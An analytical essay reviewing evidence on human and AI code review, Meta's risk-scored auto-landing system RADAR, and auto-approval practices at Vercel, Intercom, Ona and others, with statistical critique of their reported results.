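Few experiments measure how many faults reviewers find, and none of those described here gives a reliable rate for code written by current agents. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. They asked each developer to review three programs, one without AI and two with a ready-made review to start from. Without AI, developers found a median of 50% of the problems in a program. Most of the problems concerned structure or documentation, and people had written the programs, so this figure doesn't measure what share of an agent's bugs a reviewer would catch.

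For another program, the reviewers started from a review by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted problems on average. Their final reviews again identified a median of 50%. They mostly commented on the places GPT-4 had flagged, and their reviews together covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the reviews done without AI. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the AI review could have had any effect from halving to doubling the odds of finding a problem.

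For the remaining program, the developers received a review that listed every planted problem. They kept nearly all of its comments but saved no time. Pointing reviewers to the right place therefore helps them report problems, at least when the pointer is a specific comment. Meta's tool highlights risky lines, which could help in the same way or draw attention away from a fault elsewhere. If it highlighted the network call in the retry loop, a reviewer might check that call carefully and miss the wrong comparison two lines below.

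In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Prime Video's predictor relies heavily on complexity, and using a score like this to route changes would send reviewers the ones they are most likely to misjudge. For these changes, expert review or more tests might work better than an ordinary review.

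### Labels that change how people review

The same experiment labelled some revisions as written by AI and others as written by a person. The labels had no statistically supported effect on what participants accepted.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing human-written code. The practitioners looked longer at parts that carried an AI label, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read those parts no more closely. The researchers had planted faults but chose not to measure how many the participants found.

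In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code higher when it was attributed to a principal engineer than when it was attributed to a junior one. If an agent submits changes under the name of the person who started it, a senior engineer's name could therefore make the agent's work look better than it is.

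Butler and colleagues don't report how many planted bugs the engineers found, but some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers had to start requiring at least one comment.

*Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) reports a smaller experiment, in which 28 participants checked and repaired code that GitHub Copilot had actually written. Those who knew where the code came from did better but had a higher workload. This knowledge may have mattered more here because participants were repairing code rather than deciding whether to approve it.

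Reviewers claim to be more cautious than these experiments suggest. In a survey of 239 practitioners, 44% said they would block an AI-written pull request if some doubt remained, compared with 19% for a human-written one (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026). Any such caution may wear off. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%, while approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period.

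That study is observational, and reviewers may have learned which agents' work they could trust. But if they were instead paying less attention, a risk warning could lose its effect in the same way, and Meta's trials were too short to detect that.

An AI label is also different from a risk label. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers showed reviewers a randomly chosen risk score and counted the faults they found. Showing reviewers low scores might do more harm than showing them high scores does good. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* describes automation bias, people's tendency to check less when an automated system advises them and to miss what the system missed. A reviewer who sees "low risk" next to a change may read it less carefully. Until someone tests this, it is safer to use low scores for routing but hide them from reviewers.

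### The missing trial

Meta's trials compared normal review with more review, but an organisation that wants to land changes automatically needs to compare it with no review. It could take changes with the same risk score and randomly choose which ones a person reads.

The system would make the choice after submission, so that authors couldn't take more care over changes they knew nobody would read. Half the changes would go to human review, and the rest would land after the same automated checks. The organisation would count incidents, reverts and later fixes in both groups for several months, since many faults take that long to surface. It would have to keep each change in its original group, even if the author abandoned it after a reviewer's comment, because review works partly by stopping bad changes from landing.

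The unreviewed group would reveal how often changes are harmful when submitted, which past data can't. Comparing the two groups would show how much of that harm review prevents.

The trial would have to be large because incidents are rare among low-scoring changes. In Meta's 2023 data, the half of changes that the best model ranked safest caused one incident per 2,600 changes. If review had been catching half of the harmful changes, the rate without review would be one per 1,300. A trial would then need about 61,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisation that supplied the data would produce that many low-scoring changes in about four months, and the trial would cause about 24 extra incidents.

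Showing that review makes little difference would be much harder. If review had no effect, ruling out a 25% increase in incidents would take about 650,000 changes per group. A smaller company could count ordinary defects instead, since about 1,100 changes per group would be enough to detect a rise in the defect rate from 2% to 4%. This wouldn't show how many of the extra defects would become incidents.

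Many agent-written changes have already been merged without review, but maintainers didn't choose them at random. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests merged without review in public repositories fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. Maintainers may have skipped review when a change looked easy or when they had already checked it elsewhere. Comparing those changes with reviewed ones would mix the effect of review with the maintainers' reasons for skipping it.

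The trial should also cover more than one range of scores, starting with the lowest and moving up only if the results are acceptable. For each range, the organisation would calculate how many incidents review prevents per 1,000 changes. If that number is no higher for high-scoring changes than for low-scoring ones, the organisation gains nothing by using the score to decide which changes people read, even if the score predicts incidents well.

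## Meta's deployed system for landing low-risk changes without human review

Meta has landed more than 300,000 changes through RADAR, a system that lets low-risk changes skip the usual human review, and it published the results in May 2026. It has not published a trial that randomly picks changes to land without human review. In November 2022, the company still described a rule that someone had to review every change, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). It first used its risk score for the smaller decision of which changes could land during a code freeze.

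### Code freezes

Many companies freeze a separate release branch while other work continues. Meta's developers all land their changes in one shared version of the code, so a freeze there holds up everyone it covers. To hold up fewer people, Meta asked experts to list the riskiest parts of the codebase and gated only changes to those parts. The author of a gated change has to give a reason, and sometimes get approval, before landing it.

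*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts' list with two logistic regressions on past changes. The list gated 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. When gating the same number of changes, the model that scored each file's risk caught 56% of incidents, and the model that scored each change's risk caught 60.8%.

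Meta used the file model for three days of record traffic in July 2023. The model gated 26% of changes. Engineers landed about a third of their gated changes by choosing an accepted reason, and 17% of all changes had to wait until the three days were over. Mockus and colleagues report no incidents in one passage and no major incidents in another.

Meta switched to the change model for the winter freeze of 2023. It gated 16% of changes, and authors landed 5.7% anyway after giving a reason. Compared with the freeze a year earlier, developers landed 42% more changes and Meta had 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per landed change fell by about two thirds.

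The risk score probably didn't cause all of that drop. The comparison has no control group, and the gate seems to have stopped too few harmful changes to explain it. The model caught 60.8% of incidents when it gated 27.3% of changes, so it would have caught fewer with only 16% gated, and authors landed about a third of the gated changes anyway. Unless they were very good at picking the harmless ones, the gate held back well under half of the harmful changes. The previous winter's freeze had also held some back.

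A gate can also postpone an incident without preventing it. A faulty change that waits until January may cause an incident then, outside the period Meta compared. Mockus and colleagues say the main purpose of weekend freezes is to move incidents to weekdays.

The freezes also didn't test landing changes without review, because changes still normally went through peer review first. In the regression, having more reviewers predicted higher risk, probably because engineers ask more people to look at changes that worry them. A score calculated before review can make little use of the number of reviewers.

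According to Meta, the score had helped it eliminate major code freezes by August 2025. During one partner event in 2024, developers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. Meta says the effect on production was minimal but doesn't give the number of incidents.

### The growth in code

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) in response to a shortage of reviewers. Changes per developer rose 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that rise. Changes landed by people also got longer, with 105.9% more significant lines than a year earlier. If both increases apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines. Adams and colleagues report that some large groups have thousands of changes waiting for review.

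### Four paths

RADAR first sorts changes by whether a person or a bot submitted them. It then sorts the bots' changes by the kind of tool that made them.

| | Deterministic script | Script that uses a language model | Agent runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta vets in advance | The script | The script's configuration | The runbook | The author's role, tenure and on-call duty |
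| Risk score threshold | None | P20 | P50 if on an allowlist, otherwise P20 | P5 by default |
| AI review of each change | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean 60-day record | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Daily cap | None | None | 10 to 2,000 changes | None |

A deterministic script makes a fully specified edit, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to a new one. Meta reviews the script once, and the script's changes then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. If a script uses a language model, its edits can differ from one file to the next, so RADAR checks each change.

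A runbook is a prepared prompt for RACER, Meta's coding agent for routine work such as deleting unused code or moving to a new framework. RACER can also find problems on code quality dashboards, create its own tasks and submit the fixes, so a change may land without anyone having requested or read it.

Changes written by people go through two steps. If a change passes the first, RADAR Verification, its author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also passes the second, RADAR Approval, it doesn't need the later review. The criteria for RADAR Approval are stricter, but Adams and colleagues don't list them. Authors can still wait for a human reviewer.

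Most technical staff qualify as authors if they belong to an on-call rotation, though software engineering interns have to wait 60 days. A guide to AI coding for developers of the PyTorch machine learning library describes RADAR as "predicated on trust of the author" (PyTorch, 2026).

The human path probably handles a lot of AI-written code, because an engineer who uses a coding agent can submit the result under their own name. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurred. The same edit could therefore be held to a P5 threshold if an engineer submits it and a P50 threshold if an allowlisted runbook does. This is somewhat reasonable, because a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a track record on it, while an engineer may submit any kind of change.

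RADAR excludes some code on every path, including open source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. On the human path, it also rejects drafts, changes that a reviewer has turned down, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. A denylist permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised.

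Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. Adams and colleagues report that OrgA, the organisation for which Meta originally developed the risk score, has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that it effectively bypasses the score and relies on the AI reviewer. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they say that OrgA uses P50 and P20 for its bots. The published results combine all organisations, so they don't show how many changes landed without any use of the risk score.

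### The AI reviewer

The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and sorts each edit into categories. Safe categories include deleting unused code, reformatting, adding tests or logging, and adding defensive checks. The reviewer also checks for risk signals, such as bugs, security holes, slow code, large structural changes and a high estimated review effort. It approves a change only if it finds no risk signal, every edit falls into a safe category, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

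The paper's second description is looser. When a change alters what the program does, the reviewer judges whether it is correct and low-risk enough to land without human review. Under this rule, RADAR could land small new features as well as the housekeeping changes it would mostly land under the first rule.

Adams and colleagues don't report how many bugs the reviewer misses or how often it is right when its confidence is 8 or more. Abreu and colleagues avoided written risk ratings because they feared the ratings would be inconsistent, and a confidence score out of 10 may be inconsistent too.

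Using both the risk score and the AI reviewer helps less if they miss the same harmful changes. Suppose the risk score lets through a fifth of harmful changes and the AI reviewer misses a fifth of the harmful changes it reads. Then 4% of harmful changes get past both if their errors are independent, but 20% do if they miss the same ones. Both now use language models that read the code, so they likely miss some of the same changes, but Adams and colleagues don't measure this overlap.

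### One change through RADAR

Suppose RACER is following a runbook that adds retries wherever a service calls a storage server. The agent writes the photo service's retry loop with the same wrong comparison as before. RACER runs its usual checks on the code and submits the change. The steps below are the ones RADAR follows, with invented figures.

1. RADAR identifies the source as a runbook that isn't on the allowlist. The runbook has landed 300 changes in the past 60 days with no incidents and few reverts or rejections. It isn't on the denylist, and it has landed four changes today out of a permitted ten.
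2. The change touches no excluded code.
3. Its risk score is at the 15th percentile, so it passes the P20 threshold.
4. The AI reviewer reads the code. Better error handling counts as safe, but the wrong comparison is a bug. If the reviewer notices it, the change goes to a person. If not, and its confidence is high enough, it approves the change.
5. The change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. It then lands and reaches production through the normal staged rollout.

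If the change had scored at the 35th percentile for risk, a person would have had to review it, unless its runbook was on the allowlist. If an engineer had asked a coding agent for the same loop and submitted it themselves, even a score at the 15th percentile would have exceeded the default threshold.

### Judging a runbook by its record

A runbook's changes can land automatically only if, over the past 60 days, the runbook has caused no incidents, had low rates of reverts and human rejections, and landed a minimum number of changes. Adams and colleagues don't specify that minimum.

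The daily caps matter because a short record is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. By the 3/*n* bound, a runbook with 300 clean changes could still have an incident rate of 1%. If Meta then raised the runbook's cap to 2,000 changes a day, that rate would mean 20 incidents a day. Meta can pause a runbook as soon as an incident is discovered, but if discovery took three days, 6,000 changes would already have landed.

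Requiring zero incidents also favours runbooks that land few changes. Suppose one runbook lands 10 changes a day and causes an average of one incident per 600 changes, while another lands 2,000 a day and causes one per 30,000. Over 60 days, the first has a 37% chance of causing no incidents, but the second has only a 2% chance because it would cause about four on average. The rule would usually block the second runbook, although its changes are 50 times safer. A limit on incidents per change, with an allowance for uncertainty in short records, would be fairer.

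The human rejection rate is a useful part of the record because it reflects problems that existed before review. People also revise many of RACER's changes, and only 59% land without human revisions. But once a runbook's changes land automatically, people stop judging most of them. After 60 days, the only rejections in the record come from changes that RADAR sent to a person or that someone stopped during the delay. To keep the rejection rate meaningful, Meta would have to send people a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves. Adams and colleagues don't mention such a sample.

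### What the incident rate shows

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. Those changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

Much of the gap must come from selection. In the 2023 backtest, the half of changes that the best model ranked safest had about one eighth the incident rate of the other half, when Meta required human review of both. RADAR also applies stricter thresholds than P50 on some paths, favours simple tasks and adds an AI reviewer, so a ratio of one fiftieth is plausible whether or not human review would have helped.

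Meta's way of counting may also make RADAR's ratios look better than they should. It divides reverts and incidents by the number of changes RADAR reviewed, not the number it landed. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR landed, the incident rate per landed change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and the revert rate would be just over half of theirs. If the counts also include changes that RADAR passed to people, the figures mix reviewed and unreviewed code. RADAR also alters the comparison group by removing low-risk changes from it. If it removed 30% of all changes and those caused almost no incidents, the incident rate among the rest would rise by 43%, even if code quality stayed the same.

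The absolute incident rate is more useful to an organisation than the ratio, because reviewing a change can prevent at most the harm that the change would cause. Meta doesn't publish the number of incidents, but the 2023 data allow a rough estimate. If other changes still cause one incident per 600, RADAR's changes cause one per 30,000, or about 18 in total. Even if reviewers would have caught every fault, Meta would have needed more than 18,000 reviews to prevent each incident.

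This is the best argument for RADAR, and it holds even though Meta didn't assign changes at random. But the true ceiling could be higher, partly because some faults may not have surfaced yet. RADAR reviewed about 25,000 changes on its busiest day, and at that pace it would reach 535,290 in about three weeks, so many of the changes may have been recent when Meta counted the incidents. On the human path, colleagues may also have caught some faults in later reviews, before an incident occurred. Adams and colleagues also point out that engineers can fix a fault without anyone recording an incident, and that incidents are hard to attribute when several changes land close together.

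Adams and colleagues also don't separate the results by path, so the results provide little information about agents. RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study. Even if all of them had gone through RADAR, RACER would have needed more than two years at that rate to land 331,720 changes. Unless it had landed many more per week earlier, most of the changes must have come from scripts and human authors. The incident rate for runbooks could therefore be several times the average without making much difference to the total.

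### Whether reviewers would have caught the faults

Experts at Meta examined every incident, and Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught any of the faults.

If so, it supports RADAR, because people who know how a fault turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to see. But the experts worked for the company that built the system, and the footnote doesn't explain how they reached their judgements. There were also few incidents. If there were 18, and the experts found none that a reviewer would have caught, reviewers could still catch up to 15% of such faults in general.

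In a stronger test, reviewers would assess a mix of the faulty changes and harmless ones without knowing the outcomes. Meta could include reverted changes, which are more common than incidents and may contain faults that are easier to spot. Paraspatki and colleagues have already run randomised experiments on review at Meta, but those tested extra review for high-risk changes.

### Moving the threshold from P25 to P50

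Meta relaxed a risk score threshold in RADAR from P25 to P50. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes. They conclude that relaxing the threshold let more changes through without making production less safe.

Adams and colleagues don't give the approval rate before the move, so the size of the increase is unknown. They also don't compare incidents before and after. Their safety figures are the same one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 changes, including any from before the move. Meta was also adding new sources and changing the models and rules during the rollout, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the results.

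A pooled incident rate can hide a higher rate among newly admitted changes. Suppose RADAR's incident rate was 1/70 of the rate for other changes before the threshold moved. If the newly admitted changes made up a fifth of RADAR's total and caused incidents three times as often as the earlier ones, the pooled rate would be 1/50 of the rate for other changes, which would still look excellent. To choose a threshold, an organisation needs the incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the paper doesn't report.

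An approval rate of 60.31% also seems too high for a threshold that admits the safest 50%. Meta may rank all changes together, with the eligible ones safer than average, or some paths may not require a change to pass the score threshold. Similarly, 26.31% of changes on the human path pass Verification, although the default threshold admits only 5%. Organisations may have set looser thresholds than the default, so the default is a poor guide to how strict RADAR is in practice.

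### How much time RADAR saves

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a reduction can't exceed 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took 3.3 times as long, a reduction of about 70%, or 330% longer, a reduction of about 77%. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

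Selection also affects these figures, since a simple change would probably close faster than a complicated one even if people reviewed both. The paper describes its method as a difference-in-differences comparison, which would compare the shift in times for RADAR's changes with the shift for similar changes outside RADAR. But it doesn't specify the model, and its results are simple comparisons with human-reviewed changes. RADAR almost certainly saves some time, because its changes don't wait for a reviewer. But the paper doesn't measure how much time reviewers saved or whether they spent it on riskier changes.

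### Effects beyond incidents

Review also teaches engineers about each other's code. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that automatic landing could reduce this learning, but say the trade-off has been favourable so far, based on a network analysis that the paper does not include. The loss may be small while RADAR mostly lands routine edits, but it would grow if engineers stopped reading larger changes to systems they have to repair.

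Another organisation could copy RADAR's rules and get worse results. Meta's automated tests, staged releases and quick rollbacks probably prevent lasting damage from some of the faulty changes RADAR approves. Adams and colleagues warn that results may differ where testing is less reliable or releases are less gradual. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that other projects are nevertheless adopting the approach, including PyTorch, with an open source version called GreenLight.

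## Reports from other organisations: automatic approval, extra testing and required sign-off

Meta trained RADAR's risk score on past incidents, but most organisations have too few incidents to do the same. Several have let AI approve changes anyway, usually by giving a language model a written description of risky changes.

These companies' accounts are weaker evidence than Meta's paper. None of the companies chose at random which changes would skip human review, so the only changes that skipped it were those that a model, a rule or the change's author had already classified as safe. Most of the accounts also come from companies that sell AI tools to developers, and in the rest, the company is defending a decision it had already made.

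### Describing risk in words

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* covers the repository for the web hosting company's marketing site, sign-up flow and dashboards. At Intercom, which makes customer service software and published *AI is approving our pull requests*, AI approves 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes the policy at Ona, which sells automated code review. GreenLight, the open source version of RADAR, follows a plan that PyTorch published in May 2026.

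| | What judges a change | What it can't approve |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Gemini, prompted to label the change high or low risk | High-risk changes, such as those to payments or authentication; 100 or more changed files; files with designated owners |
| Intercom | Several AI agents, each with one job, such as checking the logic or comparing the code with its stated purpose | Large, complex or broad changes, which the author has to break up |
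| Ona | An AI agent that reviews the code and applies six written criteria | 1,000 or more changed lines; changes to databases, data formats, infrastructure, access control or audit logs |
| GreenLight | An AI reviewer | Changes by anyone who doesn't already have approval rights over the files |

Vercel's prompt makes the model quote lines from the change before it gives a label, so that the label depends on the code and not only on the title. If the model finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change "low". Vercel says it prefers false alarms to missed risks, but this default makes the model more likely to miss faults that leave no obvious sign.

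The agent's retry loop, with its wrong comparison, would probably qualify as low risk under most of these rules because it is 60 lines long and doesn't touch payments, passwords or database structure. The rules are mainly based on which part of a system a change affects, so they can miss errors in harmless parts. Ona and Intercom also have AI agents look for bugs, so they would merge the loop only if those agents missed the wrong comparison. Vercel describes only one AI check, the classifier.

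The classifier labels 93% of data integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. About one in 13 of these changes is labelled low risk, though some may be trivial or touch files that need an owner's approval anyway. These percentages measure how well the model recognises a change's topic. Vercel doesn't report an equivalent of recall at a budget.

A simpler approach uses no model. WordPress VIP's *auto approvals* describes a bot that approves a pull request if it changes only comments or spacing in PHP code, or only certain types of file, such as images and stylesheets. A persuasive description can't affect the result. But the approved types include .json, .yml and .ini files, which often hold the configuration of a running service.

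A rule in a prompt is harder to adjust than a numerical threshold. A team that loosens a percentile threshold knows roughly how many more changes will get through, but a team that rewords a prompt has to run the new wording on past changes to find out. PyTorch's *AI Agents* reports that in October 2026 Edward Yang, who also wrote PyTorch's plan, found Claude too aggressive as a code reviewer and wrote an explanation of when a problem justifies asking for changes. The same wording may also produce different decisions with a new model, and Ona sensibly requires the head of product design and engineering to approve any change of model.

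### What happened to changes that nobody reviewed

Vercel's report is the most careful of these. The company first had the classifier label every pull request without showing engineers its reasoning, and spent about three weeks improving the prompt. It then showed engineers the labels with explanations so that they could dispute them, and finally let low-risk changes merge without review. Vercel also set conditions in advance for ending the experiment, including a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%. That is a loose limit for changes selected to be safe, but the other companies describe no such limit.

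Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none. They chose to have another 513 low-risk changes reviewed, and two of those were later reverted. Vercel calls the second group a control group and concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference.

Two reverts are too few to support much of a conclusion. If review made no difference, both of the reverts among the 1,184 changes would fall in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five. Detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.2% to 0.4% would take around 12,000 changes in each group, which is more than a year of pull requests in this repository.

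The reviewed changes may also have been riskier than the unreviewed ones to begin with, because an engineer who is unsure about a change has more reason to ask for a review. If so, similar revert rates could mean that review prevented some faults. At more than 400 pull requests a week, the 1,184 low-risk changes could have accumulated in three or four weeks, so some faults may not have surfaced before Vercel counted the reverts.

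None of the 671 changes was reverted, so the true revert rate for this kind of change is probably below 0.6%, provided engineers' mistakes weren't strongly clustered. But reverts are an imperfect measure of harm, especially where merging is quick, because an engineer can fix a small fault with another change instead of undoing the first.

The headline figure, that 58% of all pull requests skip review, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. Engineers chose to have 43% of low-risk changes reviewed, so 57% skipped review. Nearly every pull request would have to be low risk for the overall figure to reach 58%. Use may have grown since the experiment, or the 58% may refer to low-risk changes alone.

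Vercel provides some evidence on whether reviewers spend the time they save on riskier changes, a question Meta's paper left open. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%.

Some of that last increase could come from the label itself, because reviewers who are warned that a change affects authentication have an easy reason to mention security, whether or not they find a fault. Reviewers rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, about the same as the 12.4% before. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had correctly labelled it high risk, which triggered a human review, but the reviewer approved it.

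Intercom's best-known figures compare AI-written changes with those written by people. Developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For frontend code, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents this as support for automatic approval, but the figures don't separate changes approved by AI from those approved by people. Agents drive 93% of Intercom's pull requests, while AI approves 19%. If those shares apply to the revert data, people still approved at least about four fifths of the agents' changes.

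The comparison with people is doubtful too. Agents do 93% of the work, so the changes engineers still write by hand are probably unusual, perhaps because they are urgent or an agent has already failed at them. Their revert rate of 5.39%, three times Vercel's normal rate, would fit that explanation.

The direct evidence on automatic approval at Intercom is a pilot of just over 100 changes, none of which developers reverted. By the 3/*n* rule for zero observed events, the true revert rate could still be as high as 3%, almost six times the rate for AI-written backend code. In the first four weeks of wider use, AI both wrote and approved 497 changes that went to production, but Intercom doesn't give a separate revert rate for these.

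Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% over nine months while deployments doubled, so downtime per deployment fell by about two thirds. This improvement matters to customers, but automatic approval may have contributed little to it, because the company was changing much of its engineering work at the time.

An AI reviewer can catch problems that a risk score would miss. In one case from Intercom's tests, the reviewer flagged a one-line edit to text on a page. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A predictor based on the size and spread of a change would have ranked that edit among the safest.

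Ona reports that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the median lead time from 4.1 hours to 1.1 hours. The report gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so it can't show whether the faster approvals were safe. Engineers accept 88% of the AI reviewer's comments, which suggests that most of them are useful but doesn't show how many faults the reviewer misses. Missed faults matter more once the reviewer can approve changes by itself.

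The number of pull requests merged in four weeks also rose, from 1,316 to 4,149, with a team of about the same size. But the team didn't necessarily produce three times as much. Stark notes that the policy encourages smaller pull requests, because large ones are more likely to go to a person. If engineers split the same work into three pieces, the count would triple and each piece would merge sooner. Stark lists deploys per week separately, but that figure is the same count divided by four.

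Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes, to remove the temptation to game the system, but they can still decide how to divide their work. A person has to review a 1,500-line change, while two halves of 750 lines could each qualify for AI approval. Splitting a change may be an improvement, because smaller changes are usually easier to check and undo, but it makes a fault that depends on both halves harder to see.

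### Approval as a product setting

Organisations no longer have to build automatic approval themselves. GitHub announced in September that an approval by its AI reviewer, Copilot, can count towards the number of approvals a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). If a repository requires only one, Copilot's could be enough. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. An approval lapses if someone adds new commits.

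Path limits are a crude form of risk routing because they treat every edit to the same file alike. An administrator could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to payment code. GitHub doesn't report how often Copilot approves a faulty change. In October it released a benchmark for review agents, which *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes as built on representative pull requests. Buyers considering automatic approval need any such benchmark to measure the share of harmful changes that the agent would approve.

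In November, the AI company Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, presents it as a response to the queue of pull requests waiting for review. According to KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship*, the tool can review a pull request, fix what it finds and, if the team allows it, approve the result under a written policy. If the same model fixes and approves the code, the approval could be a less independent check, because the model may miss mistakes it made in the fix.

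An organisation can test an AI reviewer on its own history before giving it any authority. Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software, did this with OpenAI's Codex:

1. It reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents.
2. It ran Codex on each one as if the original review were still under way.
3. It asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether the comments would have made a difference.

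OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that the engineers said yes in more than ten cases, or about 22% of the incidents, so Datadog must have examined about 50 incidents. With so few, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 35%.

All of these changes had already passed code review, so the 22% measures only what Codex could add to Datadog's reviewers. If Codex replaced them, it might catch a larger share of all harmful changes, since many contain faults that are easier to see than the ones reviewers missed. But it might also miss faults that reviewers normally catch. The replay couldn't include those faults because they never became incidents.

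The engineers also judged the comments in hindsight, as Meta's experts did with RADAR's incidents. OpenAI, which sells Codex, doesn't say how often Codex made equally serious comments on harmless changes. If that rate were also 22%, the comments wouldn't help decide which changes need human review. Here too, a blind test that included harmless changes would deal with both problems.

### Choosing and adding tests

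Running extra tests on a risky change costs less than having an engineer review it, because a false alarm wastes machine time instead of the engineer's. Large companies already use models to choose which tests to run on a change, mostly to save money.

The best-known method is predictive test selection, which Machalica, Samylkin and colleagues at Facebook, now Meta, described in a 2019 paper of that name. Facebook's build system could list every test that depended on the edited code, but a widely used library had too many such tests to run on every change. The researchers trained a model on past test results to predict how likely each test was to fail on a given change. The model used information such as the test's recent failures and how closely the test depended on the edited files. Facebook ran only the tests whose predicted chance of failing was above a chosen threshold.

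Suppose 900 tests depend on the retry loop's files. The model might estimate a 4% chance that a storage connection test will fail and a 0.01% chance that a photo page layout test will fail. With a cut-off of 0.1%, only the storage test would run of these two.

Facebook halved the cost of testing changes by running only selected tests, while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The share is higher for faulty changes because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and running any one of those tests is enough to catch it. If each failing test had an independent 95% chance of being selected, the system would miss one in 20 changes that fail a single test but only one in 400 of those that fail two.

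These results are much better than those of the defect predictors, partly because the task is easier. Test results arrive within hours and label the training data automatically, so verification latency is low and SZZ isn't needed. But a change counts as "faulty" here only if it would fail at least one existing test. If no test counts the retry loop's attempts, the loop isn't faulty by this definition, and running all 900 tests wouldn't expose the bug.

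Selecting tests is also different from deciding how much testing a change needs. PyTorch does a simple version of the latter by automatically starting additional tests depending on which files a change touches, as a developer explains in the forum discussion *About PyTorch CI*. Risk-based fuzzing, as in *Raise or Check?*, goes further because it can expose faults that no existing test covers, as long as they have a visible effect such as a crash. A loop that makes one attempt too many would probably have no such effect.

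The two kinds of prediction can also be wrong about the same change. A small change with a reassuring history may get a low risk score, skip human review and receive fewer tests, for the same reasons. An organisation that uses both could avoid this by running the full set of dependent tests on every change that lands without review. The extra machine time would usually cost less than the review it replaces.

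### A named person, whatever the score

Some rules require human approval no matter how safe a change looks. At Vercel, files with designated owners always need human review, even if the classifier labels the change low risk. RADAR's exclusion of code under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act works the same way. These rules are based on what a fault in the code could damage, not how likely a fault is.

Companies disagree about whether auditors require a person to approve each change. Many software companies undergo SOC 2 audits, which examine how they control access and changes to their systems. At Ona, AI can approve a pull request, but a person always merges it, and the company treats that merge as the approval for its audit. Vercel argues that frameworks like SOC 2 require a consistent and documented process, not manual review. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding automatic approval and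 says its records meet their requirements. These audits check that a company follows its process, so passing one doesn't show that the process catches faults.

Under PyTorch's May 2026 guidance, an author who uses AI-written code in place of their own work should read every line and is responsible for all of it. At the time, PyTorch didn't accept AI-generated code into its main repository unless someone had read it. Similarly, the Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants doesn't allow an AI agent to add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs, so a person has to add it and take responsibility for the patch.

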